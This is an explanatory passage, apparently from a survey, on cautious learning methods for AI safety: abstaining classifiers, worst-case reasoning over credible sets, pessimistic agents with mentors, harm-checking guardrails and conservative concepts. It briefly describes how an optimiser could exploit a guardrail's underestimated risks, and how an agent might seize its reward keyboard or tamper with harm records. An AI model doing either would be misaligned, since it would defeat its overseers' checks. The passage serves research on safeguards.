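The guarantee depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension *d* of the hypotheses, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of errors and the share of wrongly rejected ordinary inputs both stay, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

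With *d* = 10 and a million examples, this is about 2%. The true rule also has to be among the hypotheses and stay the same between training and testing. If the test inputs look nothing like the training data, Rejectron may reject all of them.

For a burrito maker, 2% may be too much. A few poisoned burritos in a large batch can get through, because Rejectron looks only for disagreements that affect many inputs. The proof covers an adversary who chooses the batch before Rejectron selects which inputs to reject, but a search that starts afterwards, once the accepted region is fixed, could find one of the remaining errors.

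A learner that must make no errors and rarely abstain can need an exponential number of examples, even when the test inputs are like the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Jyrki Kivinen that shows this for rules shaped like rectangles, which set a lower and an upper limit on each measurement.

### When some hypothesis excludes everything new

The main objection to unanimity is that a learner with enough hypotheses will abstain on everything. For example, a learner might be given the numbers from 1 to 100, with 3, 5, 13 and 19 labeled as accepted and 4, 14 and 28 as rejected. The rules "odd numbers", "primes", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" all fit these labels. Among the unlabeled numbers, all four rules accept 7, 11 and 17 and reject 46 even numbers, but they disagree about the other 44. If the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is added, the learner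 no longer accepts any unlabeled number. If "everything except 4, 14 and 28" is added too, it no longer rejects any and so abstains on all of them.

If the set contains every possible concept, the learner abstains on every unlabelled number. For any consistent hypothesis that accepts 7, there is another that rejects 7 but agrees with it on every other number. Exactly half of the 2^93 consistent hypotheses therefore accept 7, and the same is true of every other unlabelled number, so a majority vote on any of them would tie. The textbook chapter concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it hasn't seen.

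The designer can make the learner less conservative by limiting how complicated a hypothesis can be, but has to restrict the form of the rules as well as their length. Writing down a number from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 bits. Counting only the numbers in each rule, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" takes 13.3 bits and the list of four examples takes 26.6, so a limit of 20 bits excludes the list and the learner accepts 7, 11 and 17 again. More examples lengthen the list but not the range, which makes the limit easier to set. But "odd numbers except 7" contains one number and takes only 6.6 bits. If the learner's language has a word for "except", any limit that allows the range also allows a rule excluding each new number.

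The same difficulty arises with burritos, since "contains no ricin" and "contains no beans" are about equally simple, so a system that labels burritos would have to abstain on every bean burrito. A system that makes burritos can leave out both ingredients, because it needs only one acceptable burrito. If each hypothesis excludes some ingredient that none of the five examples contained, a new combination of familiar ingredients satisfies them all. The system would fail to find an acceptable burrito only if some hypothesis could exclude that particular combination. Arbitrary lists of exceptions can do this, but ranges over a single measurement can't, because any range that contains 6 and 8 also contains 7.

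The learner could also ignore hypotheses with very little posterior weight, such as "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" under weak sampling, but it would then sometimes ignore the true one.

The learner could also ask for labels. If each question splits the version space in half, about 20 questions are enough to narrow a million hypotheses to one. Khani and colleagues needed half as many labels when their program asked only about phrases it couldn't already work out. Questions help much less when the set contains every possible concept, because a label for 7 then gives no information about 11. *Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, warns that a learner choosing its own questions may ask people "weird" ones that teach it little, and suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of what people ask. In the burrito example, someone must also be able to detect the poison before anyone eats it.

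### Wrong labels

A single wrong label removes the true rule from the version space. Eventually there may be no hypothesis left that fits all the data, which would reveal the problem, but until then the remaining hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer. In Yudkowsky's example, a scarf mislabelled as a strawberry eliminates every hypothesis about strawberries but leaves "whatever gets the button pressed". A Bayesian mixture would only have reduced the weight of the strawberry hypotheses.

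Khani and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on the number of errors and keeping every hypothesis within that limit. Their guarantee still holds, but the larger set of hypotheses agrees on fewer inputs. In the number example, suppose one label may be wrong and the rules can be odd numbers or primes within any range. "Odd numbers from 3 to 13" is now possible, with 19 as the wrong label, so the learner stops accepting 17. It still accepts 7 and 11, because a range that leaves out either one contradicts at least two labels.

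Li and colleagues' method for handling random errors removes a hypothesis only after its predictions have been worse than a rival's over many disagreements. This can take many questions. Even estimating how often a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 tosses by their formula. They left open how to adapt KWIK to cases where the true rule is outside the hypothesis set.

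Other researchers drop the assumption that a perfect hypothesis exists. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that, under certain conditions, a learner that abstains on a shrinking region can match the best hypothesis in its set everywhere else, though the computation is hard in general. Matching the best hypothesis helps only if that hypothesis rejects poison. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, look for a classifier with almost no false positives that misses only slightly more positives than the best such rule in its class. Their method randomly turns almost half of the positive labels negative and then trains an ordinary learner. Rejecting a true positive then raises the training error very little, while accepting a true negative raises it as much as before. But false positives need to be rare only among inputs like the training data,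 so a classifier can meet this standard and still accept every poisoned burrito.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that noise is especially harmful when the test inputs can be anything. If the best hypothesis is wrong on a share η of the labels, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below roughly √η. If η is 1%, for example, errors and rejections together can be around 10%.

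### Yudkowsky's second conjecture

Yudkowsky was right that fitting many hypotheses at once can make a classifier cautious. If every dangerous object is rejected by at least one hypothesis, and no wrong label has eliminated the hypotheses needed to reject them, even a very powerful search can't find a dangerous object that all the hypotheses accept.

Imagining many hypotheses isn't enough to produce a usable burrito maker. If the set has too few, they may all accept something poisonous, but each added hypothesis can either make the system safer or rule out another good burrito. If the set includes "only these five objects", every burrito beyond those five scores 0, so the scores don't distinguish wholesome burritos from poisoned ones. Someone has to choose a set that includes "not poisonous" and leaves out "only these five objects", which is much the same choice that Arbital's "simple but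 narrow" rule requires.

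## Taking the worst case over a credible set

If every hypothesis must accept an object, even "only these five objects" can block a new burrito. Averaging over the hypotheses avoids this, but those with high posterior weight can then outweigh the one about poison. A compromise is to let only hypotheses with enough posterior weight block an object. These hypotheses form a credible set, and the learner acts on the most cautious of them.

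In the number example, the five rules have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001 under weak sampling. Suppose the learner adds rules to its set, starting with the highest weight, until the set holds more than 99% of the total. It stops after four and leaves out "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", so the designer doesn't have to find that troublesome rule. The four rules in the set all accept 7, 11 and 17, so the learner accepts those numbers too, but it still does not label 97 positive.

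The true rule can drop out of the set in the same way. A set that covers 99% of the weight includes a narrow burrito rule with a weight of 0.2. But if that rule's weight were 0.005, the set would contain only the broad rule, and the learner would accept the poisoned burrito. Much of the theory therefore concerns how large the set must be to include the true rule.

### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

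Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied the idea to an agent that acts to earn rewards. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. At each step the agent takes the heaviest world-models until their combined weight exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does best in the worst of these worlds:

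$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here *M^β* is the credible set, and *V* is the expected reward of policy π if world-model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a familiar recipe scores 0.7 in every world, while a recipe with an unknown mushroom scores 0.9 in a world with weight 0.9 and 0 in a world with weight 0.1. The mushroom recipe averages 0.81, so an agent that maximizes the average score will choose it. Now consider an agent that maximizes the worst-case score over the credible set. If β is 0.95, the set includes both worlds, so the mushroom recipe's worst case is 0 and the agent cooks the familiar recipe. If β is 0.85, the set contains only the world with weight 0.9, so the mushroom recipe's worst case is 0.9 and the agent chooses it.

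An agent like this might never learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

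Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They don't say how long this takes. They also show that the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

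### Events that have never happened before

Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not yet happened, such as someone putting ricin in a burrito. Consider a twin of the true world that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pays no reward ever again. If the twin has prior weight *w_E*, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

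The mentor may still cause *E*. The proof has four steps:

1. Until *E* happens, the twin and the true world make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.
2. The true world's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the same goes for the twin's. With β close enough to 1, the twin stays in the credible set.
3. In the twin world, an action that causes *E* earns nothing from then on, so its worst-case reward is zero.
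4. The agent therefore prefers any action with a better worst case. If there isn't one, it asks the mentor.

The reward-seeking twins that make a Bayesian imitator a weak safeguard keep their weight for the same reason. An optimiser can exploit them if the learner averages over its hypotheses, but they make a learner that takes the worst case more careful.

The designer doesn't have to think of ricin, because the agent's hypotheses already include a world where ricin is disastrous. The hypotheses only need to be rich enough to detect when the event occurs. The mentor doesn't have to recognise ricin either, as long as the mentor doesn't cook with it. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with having a person watch and intervene, since people may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves.

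But "the first burrito with beans" is about as simple an event as "the first burrito with ricin". An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the ricin will probably also avoid the beans, until the mentor makes a bean burrito. The theorem is about new events, and it applies to harmful ones only because many disasters are new.

The guarantee also requires β to be extremely close to 1. If the twin takes 20 bits to specify, its prior is about one in a million, and a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should raise the weight of the true world. That helps with only part of the problem. The twin starts with less weight than the true world because its program also has to describe *E*, and mentoring without *E* doesn't change the ratio of their weights, however long it lasts.

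### Imitating a person with the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses a credible set to imitate a person. Each hypothesis is a model of how that person chooses actions. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models, so a smaller α gives a larger set. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

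Suppose the set contains two models of a cook choosing a filling:

| | Rice | Beans | Mushrooms | Ask the cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The imitator never chooses mushrooms by itself, because the cook may be someone who never would. A Bayesian mixture would choose them occasionally.

Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow an environment that never resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows. If the correct model of the person has prior weight *w*, it stays in the credible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. While it remains there, the imitator can't choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. Events that would be extremely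 unlikely with the person in charge therefore stay unlikely, although the upper bound on their probability falls only slowly as their probability under the person falls.

Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the pattern of recommendations clearly doesn't match their tastes. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α is 10^(−14). Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, with requests in about 12,300 of them. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. At one point, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the models in the set, and the imitator used 0.11.

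The theory is far more pessimistic about how often the imitator asks. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step *t* and |*A*| is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The total is finite, so the imitator asks for help less and less often. With equal priors on the travel agent's 531,441 models, however, the limit on the total is about 2 × 10^50. The guarantee that requests eventually die out is useful in principle, but a designer can't use the formula to estimate how much help the imitator will need.

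Practical systems also ask for help when they are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 imitator by Menda and colleagues that defers to a person when several trained models disagree. A 2021 system by Hoque and colleagues starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the person less often. Researchers tested these systems in environments that restart.

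### The imitator as a safeguard

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues propose using this pessimistic imitator, in place of a Bayesian one, as the reference when a limit on KL divergence restricts further training. For a new policy π, the pessimistic imitator ν_α and the real person μ, the inequality goes the right way:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) \le \mu(a) \text{ for every action } a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

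The divergence averages log(π/ν_α), so a smaller ν_α makes it larger. A policy that stays within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the person. If the person never presses a certain button, the imitator assigns pressing it zero probability, and any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator never presses it either. Both results hold as long as the correct model of the person is in the credible set.

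The imitator may assign zero to every available action, in which case no policy is within any finite limit, so the new policy must be free to choose nothing and ask for help. The restriction also excludes good actions that no person would take, which limits how far the system can outperform people. Cohen and colleagues did not test this proposal experimentally because they knew of no practical way to approximate the imitator for a large language model. They considered substituting several trained models, but were reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there was strong evidence that the models covered all the plausible alternatives.

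### Deriving a limit on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of set to check actions proposed by another system. Each hypothesis predicts the observations and gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The check rejects an action if the most pessimistic hypothesis in the set puts that probability above a threshold.

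For this to be safe, the true hypothesis has to stay in the set. Let *w_t* be its weight after *t* observations. When a new observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{w_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{w_t} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{mix}}(z)}{P^*(z)}$$

where *P\** is the probability under the true hypothesis and *P*_mix is the probability under the Bayesian mixture. Observations really occur with probability *P\**, so the expected value is

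$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \frac{1}{w_t} \sum_{z} P^*(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(z)}{P^*(z)} \le \frac{1}{w_t}$$

The *P\** terms cancel, and the mixture's probabilities add up to at most 1. The inverse of the truth's weight therefore never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value by δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior *w*₀.

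The set uses the same α as the imitator's, and every hypothesis with a weight of at least α belongs to it. If α is less than δ*w*₀, the truth stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the truth is in the set,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{truth}) \;\le\; \max_{h \,\in\, \text{set}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, h)$$

for every possible action *x*. The observations don't have to be independent, so they can depend on what the system did before.

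If observations are independent, a simpler rule is to use the harm estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm estimate. The true hypothesis eventually has the most weight, and from then on this estimate is at least as high as the true one. But nobody knows when that happens. A version of the rule for dependent data divides the largest product by δ*w*₀, which often gives a limit above 1 and therefore no information.

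### A numerical case

Suppose a cook starts using a new mushroom that harms 0.1%, 10% or 50% of the people who eat it. These three hypotheses have priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the 10% hypothesis is true. The designer wants a 95% guarantee, so α has to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and we set it to 0.009.

At first all three hypotheses are in the set, and the highest harm estimate is 50%. After four harmless burritos, the weight of the 50% hypothesis falls to 0.0075 and it leaves the set, so the highest estimate drops to 10%. After ten, the weights are 0.908, 0.091 and 0.0001. The Bayesian mixture's risk estimate is then 1.0%, while the highest estimate in the credible set is still 10%, which is correct. A system that rejects anything above 5% would accept the next mushroom burrito if it used the mixture, but reject it if it used the highest estimate in the credible set.

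After 34 harmless burritos in a row, the 10% hypothesis leaves the set, and the highest estimate falls to 0.1%. A mushroom that harms 10% of people would produce such a run 2.8% of the time, which is within the 5% chance of failure that the designer accepted.

In this example, each burrito is evidence about the mushroom, so the set can narrow. In the original burrito problem, wholesome burritos don't change the relative weights of the broad and narrow rules under weak sampling, so a set that contains the narrow rule will keep excluding poisoned burritos however many wholesome ones arrive.

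### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a "bandit", a row of ten slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each arm has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and random noise is added to each pull. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 pulls. High rewards are dangerous by design, and the agent prefers arms it expects to pay well. It begins by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists.

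A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high. If it forbids every arm, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions when the permitted risk was small. At a permitted risk of 10% per pull, it had many. Twenty-five pulls at that risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time.
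- The plain Bayesian mixture had no explosions at small permitted risks. At larger ones it had many, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the list.
- The credible set with α close to 0 rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1 it rejected very little, and explosions were common.
- With α in between, the credible set performed much like the mixture. Sometimes it had fewer explosions and more reward, and sometimes the reverse.
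- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the credible set with a small α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee if α is above about 0.001. The settings that produced a useful amount of reward therefore probably had little or no guarantee. In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues found that with a larger α the set overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate, so most of the overestimates were for safer arms.

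The conditions were favourable because the true list was always among the hypotheses, and there were only 1,024 of them, so the agent could keep track of every one. The conditions also suited the mixture, because each reward carried information about the other arms and the agent soon learned which arms were dangerous. The experiment provides little evidence about dangers that familiar data give no information about, where a credible set should have its largest advantage.

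### Computation, excess caution and the prior

Computing an exact posterior over a rich class of hypotheses is usually impossible. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with very simple classes. Bengio and colleagues expect the credible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, and suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to find cautious hypotheses quickly. The estimates will contain errors, and an agent that proposes actions may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would bring back the problem of searching for a classifier's mistakes.

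Excess caution may be just as hard to fix. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still label a harmless action harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless actions, but each demonstration helps only with the hypotheses it contradicts. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which preparing for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

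A pessimistic agent can still use any regularity that every hypothesis in its set supports. Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without a proof, that people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain, so a 99% pessimistic agent might outperform a human mentor.

The right size for the set depends on the true hypothesis's prior weight, which the designer doesn't know. Suppose the designer in the mushroom example fears that the true hypothesis is one nobody has listed, with a prior of one in a million, and so sets α just below 5 × 10^(−8). The 50% hypothesis then stays in the set for 22 harmless burritos instead of 4, and the 10% hypothesis for 150 instead of 34. A larger α makes the system more useful, but the guarantee no longer covers true hypotheses with very low priors. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general advice on choosing α.

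### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these guarantees assume realisability. Cohen and Hutter consider the assumption harmless if the hypotheses include every world-model a computer can run, but no real system can use such a class. Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many practical settings, because a model of a person will never match the person exactly.

A simple example in Bengio and colleagues' paper shows how badly a learner can do when none of its hypotheses is true. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, with equal priors. Under one, heads has a probability above 50%, say 60%, and under the other, tails has that same probability. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails fluctuates without limit, so the learner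 never stops switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

Now suppose heads means harm, so the true risk is 50%. After 10,000 tosses, a credible set with α at 0.01 contains both hypotheses only about 9% of the time. About 46% of the time it contains only the hypothesis that puts the risk at 40%, so even the worst case in the set underestimates the risk. This underestimate becomes slightly more common with more tosses. No guarantee like the 95% one holds here, because the true hypothesis started with a weight of zero.

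With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best predict the observations. In the coin example, two hypotheses predict equally well, so the learner keeps switching between them. But even when one hypothesis predicts the observations best, it may be wrong about harm. If a learner has no concept of poison, its best hypothesis may predict the look and weight of every burrito almost perfectly and still accept one laced with ricin.

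As with unanimity, a false hypothesis can serve in place of the true one, in this case if its harm estimate is at least as high. A crude hypothesis such as "unfamiliar ingredients are dangerous" can therefore protect people from a poison that the learner can't represent, but it also excludes harmless unfamiliar ingredients. Two other ideas have not yet been proved. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best available approximation to a person rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either.

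### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

Even if the true hypothesis is in the set, the data may not distinguish it from a hypothesis about the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare one hypothesis in which the variable "harm" means that harm has occurred with another in which it means that someone or something has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording process works, so even a million correct records leave their relative weights unchanged.

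A single false record can shift the odds towards the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a burrito makes someone ill but is recorded as having hurt nobody. If that record has a probability of 1% under the hypothesis about real harm and 99% under the hypothesis about records, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the hypothesis about records. In the same way, Yudkowsky's mislabelled scarf favours "whatever gets the button pressed" over "strawberry".

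A credible set offers some protection before the first failure. With a small enough α, both hypotheses will probably be in the set while the records are correct. If the hypothesis about real harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system will reject the first attempt to tamper. An average might not reject it if the hypothesis about records has most of the weight. But after a false record enters the data, the true hypothesis may fall out of the set.

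Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about rewards. In one world-model, reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously expects little reward from doing so, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as reassuring but informal, and say that reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard than worrying ones.

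### LawZero's guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for "Scientist AI", a design from the Montréal research organisation LawZero. At its core is a predictor that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Its training data distinguish "a source claimed X" from "X is true", and the predictor has to estimate whether X is true as a separate, unobserved fact. This addresses part of the problem with false records. If a hypothesis allows that 10% of reports are wrong, the report that nobody was hurt counts against it by a factor of about 10 instead of 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor could still hold beliefs that it can't put into words.

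The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action with the odds if it does nothing. If the first odds exceed the second by more than a set factor, the system withholds its prediction and can fall back on a safe alternative. This is an abstaining classifier, but its harm estimate approximates the Bayesian mixture rather than the worst case over a credible set. In the mushroom example, suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if nobody serves the burrito. After ten harmless burritos, the mixture estimates that serving another multiplies the odds of harm by about 10, while the worst case over the credible set is a factor of about 111. A guardrail that blocks anything above a factor of 20 would allow the burrito if it used the mixture and block it if it used the worst case.

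The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. The probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of such predictors at any given level of training error before training starts. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training increases it at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because coordinated errors are rare and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They don't measure either number for a real system.

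The guarantee is relative to the posterior. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes that occur because the data contain too little information for the posterior to reflect a hazard. For example, if none of the ten original objects contains a particular poison, even a perfectly honest predictor may rate a burrito laced with it as probably acceptable.

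## Building a narrow boundary directly

Yudkowsky thought it might be easier to make a system cautious directly than to give it enough hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues made this one of eight research problems in their 2016 agenda. They want a conservative concept that is narrower than the simplest one that fits the examples but broader than the smallest. The smallest would contain only the screwdrivers the system has scanned, and the system can't make even those, because it can't copy a screwdriver as precisely as the scan measures it.

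The trade-off can take the form of a sum. Among the rules that fit the labels, the learner picks the one with the smallest

$$L(h) + \gamma \log_2 |h|$$

where *L(h)* is the length of the rule in bits, |*h*| is the number of items it accepts, and γ sets how much size matters. With the five number rules and their earlier priors, the learner picks "odd numbers" if γ is below 0.8, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" up to about 4.5, "primes from 3 to 19" up to about 7, and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" above that. All of these rules fit the labels, so the designer has to choose γ on other grounds. Setting it to the number of positive examples, here 4, gives the MAP choice under the size principle. A direct preference for narrow rules can therefore be equivalent to an assumption about how someone chose the examples.

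Taylor and colleagues were not sure that "conservative concept" is a single well-defined idea. They considered training one network to make objects and another to distinguish them from real ones, but the second may detect differences that the first can't remove, for example because it lacks the right shade of paint. They also suggested accepting only what is unambiguously positive, which again raises the question of whether the hypotheses agree.

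### Deferring where training data are thin

Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, worked out a rule that makes no assumption about which hypotheses are true. For each input *x*, the system uses its classifier with probability π(*x*) and otherwise defers to a person, at a cost of *k*. Using the classifier on *x* has an unknown cost *c(x)*, which is never negative. The system knows only that this cost averages at most 1 on the training distribution:

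$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,c(x) \le 1$$

If it expects the next input to come from *p*_test, its expected cost is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\big[\pi(x)\,c(x) + (1-\pi(x))\,k\big]$$

The system prepares for the worst cost function that the training result allows. That function puts the whole cost on a single input, where it can reach 1/*p*_train(*x*). The classifier's expected cost is then *p*_test(*x*)π(*x*)/*p*_train(*x*). To keep this at or below some limit *d* wherever the cost falls, while using the classifier as often as possible, the system sets

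$$\pi(x) = \min\left(1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right)$$

The total cost is then at most

$$d + k \sum_x \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{test}}(x) - d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\big)$$

and the system picks the *d* that makes this smallest.

Suppose a classifier has to judge burritos with these fillings:

| Filling | Share of training data | Expected share of new inputs | Highest possible cost | Classifier use if *k* = 20 | Classifier use if *k* = 200 |
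|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 50% | 40% | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Beans | 49% | 30% | 2.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Mushrooms | 1% | 20% | 100 | 4% | 100% |
| Something new | 0% | 10% | unlimited | 0% | 0% |

The classifier may be good at mushrooms, but they were so rare in training that its loss could be 100 on each one and still average 1 overall. If the loss for deferring is 20, the best *d* is 0.8 and the system nearly always defers on mushrooms. If the loss for deferring is 200, which is more than the loss from the worst mistake on a mushroom, the best *d* is 20 and the system never defers on them. The system always defers on a filling that was absent from training, whether ricin or a harmless herb.

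Taylor listed several difficulties. If inputs carry timestamps, every new input is dated later than all the training data, so the system defers almost every time. Deleting the timestamps would help, but someone would have to decide that dates don't matter. She was also uneasy that the system sometimes uses the classifier on inputs it has good reason to distrust, like the 4% of mushroom burritos in this example. That is optimal against an adversary with a limited budget, but she suspected a flaw in the approach. The rule also needs an accurate prediction of future inputs, and the analysis leaves out cases where the system's decisions change which inputs it receives later.

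Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtained a limit of nearly the same form without knowing either distribution. Like Rejectron, their learner sees the unlabelled test inputs first. It abstains where this most reduces its worst-case loss over the version space. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs α, the expected loss per input is at most

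$$\min_{m \ge 1}\left[\alpha \sum_x \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{test}}(x) - m\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\big) + \frac{2Vm\log_2 3n}{n}\right]$$

where *V* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of training examples and also of test inputs. For the burritos in the table, with *V* = 10, a million examples and α = 0.1, this is about 0.019. But the method relies on a set of hypotheses again, and the true rule has to be in it.

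### Positive examples only

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor leaves out the negative examples. Her system has files that record the position of every atom in some real burritos, and it learns a probability distribution *b* over such files. Printing a random sample from *b* should give something much like a real burrito. The danger comes from the printer's limits. If the only burritos it can print contain something harmful, restricting *b* to printable ones guarantees a harmful burrito, however unlikely *b* makes it. Taylor therefore measures how far a new distribution *f* departs from *b* in "bits of unnaturalness":

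$$N = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

No burrito is more than 2^*N* times as likely under *f* as under *b*. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm under *f* is therefore at most 2^*N* times the expected harm under *b*. If the printer can make one in a thousand natural burritos, *N* is about 10 and the expected harm is at most a thousand times that of a natural burrito.

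The system samples burritos rather than searching for the most probable one, and the difference is important. A commenter suggested favouring burritos with low information content, meaning high probability. The reply was that these would be small, cold and crystalline, because a warm burrito's atoms can be arranged in so many ways that each arrangement is improbable.

The limit weakens quickly over a series. Three independent burritos at 10 bits each total 30 bits, which allows a billionfold increase in expected cost. But under a strict limit on *N*, the system may be able to make only near copies, because any new way of cooking produces burritos that were improbable before. The method also still relies on hypotheses, since Taylor's system learns *b* with a variant of Solomonoff induction, which is a Bayesian mixture over computable distributions.

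Learning theorists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which each hypothesis is a set of items. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) describe the most cautious learner, which applies the unanimity rule using only positive examples.

How well the learner does depends on the shapes it considers. If the hypotheses are boxes, it accepts the smallest box around the examples, which comes close to the true box with enough data. If they are half-planes, each covering everything on one side of a line, it accepts the smallest convex polygon containing the examples. A theorem from 1989, quoted by Ben-David and colleagues, implies that no learner can reliably learn half-planes from positive examples alone, because polygons can have any number of sides. Unlabelled data can help, and according to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning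 Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), Mansouri and Ben-David proved in 2025 that for some sets of hypotheses, no number of positive examples can replace it.

### Penalising volume

Turner's proposal keeps the negative examples and changes what the classifier minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{errors} + g(V) + \lambda R$$

Here the volume *V* is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class rather than to "unknown", *R* is the classifier's complexity, and *g* turns the volume into a penalty. Turner explains in *Open-Category Classification* that the classifier may leave out a few outlying examples to keep its region small, then expand to include them as more similar examples arrive. A commenter pointed out that the volume has to be added to the errors, because if they were multiplied, a classifier could reach zero loss by calling everything unknown.

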